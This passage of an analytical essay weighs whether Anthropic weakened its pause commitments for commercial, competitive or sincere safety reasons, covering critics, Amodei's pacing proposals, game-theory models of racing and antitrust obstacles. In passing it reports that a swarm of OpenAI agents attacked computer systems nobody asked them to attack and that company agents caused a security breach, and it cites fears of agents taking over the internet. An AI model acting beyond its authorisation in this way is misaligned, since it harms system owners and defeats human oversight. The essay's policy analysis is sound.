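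Anthropic also dropped the old promise after investors had paid, which makes more sense if some of them liked it. If they had disliked it, Anthropic would have had more reason to drop it before they paid. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who criticized the change, thought it plausible that Anthropic had used its commitments to attract safety-conscious investors, but said he couldn't confirm this. Thomas declined to discuss fundraising.

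This is fairly good evidence against the idea that one group of investors demanded the change. It is much weaker evidence about whether commercial pressure in general played a part, since that pressure had been growing for years. A company that expected to need tens of billions of dollars could have worried about a pause promise well before any investor mentioned it.

The parts of the policy that Anthropic weakened are more revealing. It kept all its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons, but relaxed its promises about more capable models. One promise concerned AI that does AI research. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make a positive case for safety once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The February version changed the threshold to a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate,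 into one. Even then, Anthropic no longer promised to make the case, though it recommended that the industry do so.

In Mowshowitz's reading of its registration document, Anthropic needs AI that builds better AI to compete, so if it were worried about money, it would want more freedom at this threshold than at any other. If it had kept its old promise, it might have had to choose in November between stopping and using the escape clause. That month, it sold its shares and warned investors that it might soon reach the threshold.

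But someone who believed the safety argument would have changed the same part of the policy, because it covers the levels at which Anthropic expected the safeguards to become too hard to meet alone. Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching those levels. The registration document's emphasis on AI-built AI also doesn't show whether competing or making money matters more to the company, since the document treats AI-built AI as necessary for both.

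### What Anthropic's leaders say about money

Anthropic's leaders rarely say they are under commercial pressure themselves, but they often say the industry is. In September, Amodei wrote that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's risks more acute. In November, he called such commercial competition "very real", though he thinks a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices, can counteract it.

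Anthropic is a little more direct in its policy documents. It wrote in February that it had introduced its existing safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but that this might not remain true of stricter ones. It also warned that its safety goals could be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Anthropic thus admits that cost matters, but every company has to consider cost, and neither remark shows that cost kept it from promising to pause.

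Kaplan's fuller explanation involves both money and rivals. He told TIME that if Anthropic stopped while others went ahead, it would probably "lose relevance as an innovator who understands the frontier of the technology". That would leave it with fewer customers as well as less influence over safety.

The original policy may have given Anthropic a financial incentive to be less honest about risk. Crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Williams and Freund explain that the company had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. Removing that penalty should make it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model is dangerous, but also easier to release the model anyway.

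### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change, and they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more positively after studying it closely, mainly because the change requires Anthropic to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. They would also rather have an honest policy than a commitment the company wouldn't follow, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

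They agree that rivals are a real problem, but they think Anthropic didn't follow its own argument far enough. If only strong regulation can solve the problem, the company should have campaigned harder for it. It could also have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for safety, which would have cost relatively little and would not have depended on anyone else. I think this is the best evidence against the view that rivals alone keep Anthropic from promising to pause, because a company held back only by its competitors would have had little reason to avoid such promises.

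Mowshowitz is harsher. He accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it needed to break the promise, but he still considers the promise broken because people had relied on it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its commitments. Habryka thinks those assurances helped the company recruit people and deflect criticism. Thomas partly agrees. He wrote that the company's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and that this showed poor judgment.

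Mowshowitz worries most that Anthropic can now point to a more reckless competitor whenever it wants to continue. The new policy doesn't prevent this, but makes it harder to do quietly. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, and Anthropic must describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

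He also wrote that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. The six-week training delay in November probably doesn't meet that standard. It does show that Anthropic will sometimes slow down alone without a binding promise. But the delay was short enough to keep Anthropic near the front and may have cost very little, so it is consistent with all three explanations. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach by the company's own AI agents had earlier forced it to pause training also.

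The Pentagon dispute is better evidence that Anthropic doesn't always put money first. It kept its limits on military use even though its executives expected the company to lose hundreds of millions of dollars or more. But those limits didn't require Anthropic to stop improving its models, so the dispute doesn't show whether it would give up its place at the frontier.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

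On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized a public attack on the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors. Its signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI faster. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

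*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the Center's charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its promises to pause alone, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, described the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". That is closer to the mixed explanation than to simple greed, since a company that has convinced itself of this can act on it sincerely.

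Amodei answered some of this in his November essay, published twelve days later. He denied that Anthropic's race to the top was a race to finish safe AI before someone else finishes the unsafe kind, and pointed to the revenue and lead the company had given up for its mission. He also wants federal safety law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and recalled publicly opposing a 2025 attempt to stop states from making their own rules. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that Anthropic opposes regulation in general, but it doesn't settle whether the company weakened particular bills.

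He also conceded that the race to the top works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz takes this as an admission that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also lead on safety. He argues that if Anthropic's safety practices aren't good enough, other companies gain little from copying them, while the race still speeds up.

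Nate Soares, who signed the statement, proposes a different test in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026, writing as So8res). He isn't sure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because you can do it more safely than your competitors, but he is confident that anyone who makes that choice must do everything possible to change the circumstances that forced it. By that test, the sincere explanation looked weak in February, when Anthropic was giving up on a promise without demanding much from governments, but it looks better after Amodei's two essays.

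### What Amodei proposes instead

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). In a September essay, Amodei argued that companies should slow down now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

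His plan has three steps:

1. Each company lets independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while recognizing that it is hard to check whether they comply.

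Anthropic took the first step alone and has begun working with evaluators. The other two steps depend on other people. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now study real failures in current models. He considered the 2023 calls for a pause premature, since researchers could learn much less about these problems from the models then available.

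In November he proposed a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI, and rules on the pace of frontier development. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

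This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June statement that it expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The two positions are consistent if Amodei was rejecting an open-ended halt to AI development, rather than a temporary pause that every leading company joined. But a supplier or investor reading both could reasonably conclude that Anthropic would rather slow AI development than stop it.

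Critics see a commercial motive in this too. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leading company can gain from a speed limit that keeps its competitors behind it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

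The point about the share sale is weaker than it sounds, because the sale gave Anthropic enough cash to survive a long pause. But Karpf is right that supporting a shared slowdown doesn't prove that a company puts safety before profit, since Anthropic could want one for the sake of both safety and profit.

### Why two companies race when both would rather pause

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Two equally strong AI companies each decide whether to pause for six months or keep racing. Each is worth $100 billion if nothing goes wrong. Pausing costs a company $10 billion in lost growth and idle compute. If only one company pauses, it also loses $30 billion of business to the other. The chance of an accident that would make both companies worthless is 30% if both race, 20% if one races and 10% if neither does.

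| | Company B pauses | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A pauses** | A $81bn, B $81bn | A $48bn, B $104bn |
| **Company A races** | A $104bn, B $48bn | A $70bn, B $70bn |

Each figure is the company's value multiplied by the chance of avoiding an accident. If A pauses alone, for example, it is worth $60 billion and has an 80% chance of avoiding an accident, so its expected value is $48 billion.

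If B races, A gets $70 billion by racing and $48 billion by pausing. If B pauses, A gets $104 billion by racing and $81 billion by pausing. A therefore gets more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get $70 billion each, although they would have got $81 billion each if both had paused.

In this example, the companies race because of the customers they would win or lose, not because of their compute bills. If a pause cost nothing in growth or compute, a shared pause would be worth $90 billion to each company, but either could get $104 billion by racing while the other paused. If no customers changed supplier, pausing would be the better choice whatever the other company did.

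Beliefs about danger matter just as much. Suppose the chance of an accident were 40% with one company racing and 50% with both. Racing while the other paused would then be worth $78 billion, less than the $81 billion from a shared pause. But pausing while the other raced would be worth only $36 billion, compared with $50 billion from racing too. Each company would therefore pause only if it trusted the other to pause. Independent evaluators could provide that trust. With the original numbers, trust wouldn't be enough without a penalty for breaking the agreement. A law that took back the $30 billion gained by racing alone would reduce the payoff from doing so to $80 billion, just below the value of a shared pause.

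The table counts only what the companies would lose, while Anthropic's argument is about the danger to the world. That argument depends on the chance of an accident when one company pauses, which the example assumes rather than estimates. In the example, a lone pause reduces that chance from 30% to 20%, so a company that cared only about safety would pause alone, and one that cared only about money would race. Anthropic thinks a lone pause could increase the danger because the more careful company would drop out. If Anthropic is right, safety and money both favor racing, so we can't tell from the company's behavior which one it cares about.

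Anthropic may be right about this, but it leaves out the effect a pause could have on others. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that the company considered the risks serious, and could have pushed others to act. A lone pause would therefore be more useful if governments were already close to acting than if everyone was likely to ignore it. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every lab to pause for six months, and none did. But a pause by a leading developer would be much harder to ignore than a letter.

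### A formal model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a more general version of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

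A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The number *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. If *e* is 0, they don't care who wins, and if it is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's skill, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the team behind would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. A leader with a lead of 0.2 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2 if losing is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), but 0.4 if *e* is 0.5. With a lead of 0.5 and *e* still at 0.5, it chooses complete safety.

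This is similar to one of Anthropic's two remaining commitments, its promise to delay when it has a clear lead. It also suggests that companies could make the race safer by caring less about who wins, which is difficult when their shareholders care a lot. The researchers found that extra teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. Evaluators who work inside several companies might therefore help by checking safety but do some harm if they revealed how close the race was.

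The model assumes a single race with one winner, between teams that can't make agreements and earn nothing along the way. Real AI companies sell a series of models and can watch each other's behavior between releases, which gives them more chances to cooperate. They also have bills to pay while they wait, which the model ignores.

### What would a shared pause save?

Pausing with its rivals instead of alone would save Anthropic less money than one might expect from the argument about rivals. The table compares the cost to Anthropic of a six-month freeze on new models if it freezes alone and if every leading developer does the same. The estimates come from the cost model above and run to the end of 2027.

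| | Anthropic pauses alone | All leading developers pause |
|---|---|---|
| Existing customers leave | $8bn–$29bn | Little or nothing |
| Growth is delayed | $21bn–$65bn | Up to the same amount |
| Compute payments due during the freeze | About $35bn | About $35bn |
| Renting out spare chips | Possible, but mostly to rivals | Few buyers |
| Fall in market value | Perhaps $144bn or more | About $88bn |

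The rows overlap, so they can't be added together, and Anthropic would owe the $35 billion for compute even without a pause.

If Anthropic's sales would otherwise have grown by 6% a month, but would fall by 3% a month if it froze alone, freezing alone costs $29 billion. If its rivals freeze too, the cost drops to $21 billion, because Anthropic would still sell less than it had planned. If freezing alone would instead make sales fall by 10% a month, a shared freeze removes a little over half of the cost.

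These figures probably understate the advantage of pausing together. They are calculated as if growth would stop completely in both cases, but many businesses haven't fully adopted AI and could still buy existing models during a pause. If Anthropic paused alone, many of these new customers would choose a competitor's better model, whereas in a shared pause Anthropic could win its usual share of them.

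The estimated $88 billion fall in market value would be too low if some developers refused to join the pause. If Amodei is right that US companies lead Chinese ones by a year at most, a six-month pause by US companies alone could halve that lead.

If rivals were the only thing keeping Anthropic from pausing, it should accept a verified shared pause even though it would lose tens of billions of dollars. In June it said it expected to accept one. But it risked no money by saying so, because no such pause was close to happening, and the slower pace that Amodei now proposes would cost much less than a freeze.

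### Competition law

Even if the leading companies all wanted to pause, US law might prevent them from agreeing to. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including most agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A formal agreement to pause could easily look like one of these.

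Safety might not be a good enough defense against an antitrust claim. When engineers banned competitive bidding, the US Supreme Court rejected their argument that competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks courts might treat AI more leniently because the possible harm is so large, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

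The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. If each company decides for itself to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement but still risky. The features that would make a shared pause reliable, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, would also help prove an illegal agreement.

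Amodei asked in September for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that the European Union couldn't grant an equivalent, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Altman soon said OpenAI wouldn't wait for permission, and the company confirmed it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

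On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that they had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the legal risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, so the companies can't defend themselves just by showing that their concerns were sincere.

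Many competition experts don't want to give AI companies an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, and one warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. But many of them thought official guidance would help, especially if regulators quickly told companies whether a particular plan was acceptable.

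A law that required every frontier developer to stop at certain thresholds would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. It could also penalize a company that didn't stop, which would be hard to do under a voluntary agreement. In June, Felstead thought Congress was unlikely to pass such a law soon. Amodei's November proposal could lead to one if it included binding limits. Until a law passes, Anthropic can legally slow down alone much more easily than it can agree with its rivals to slow down together.
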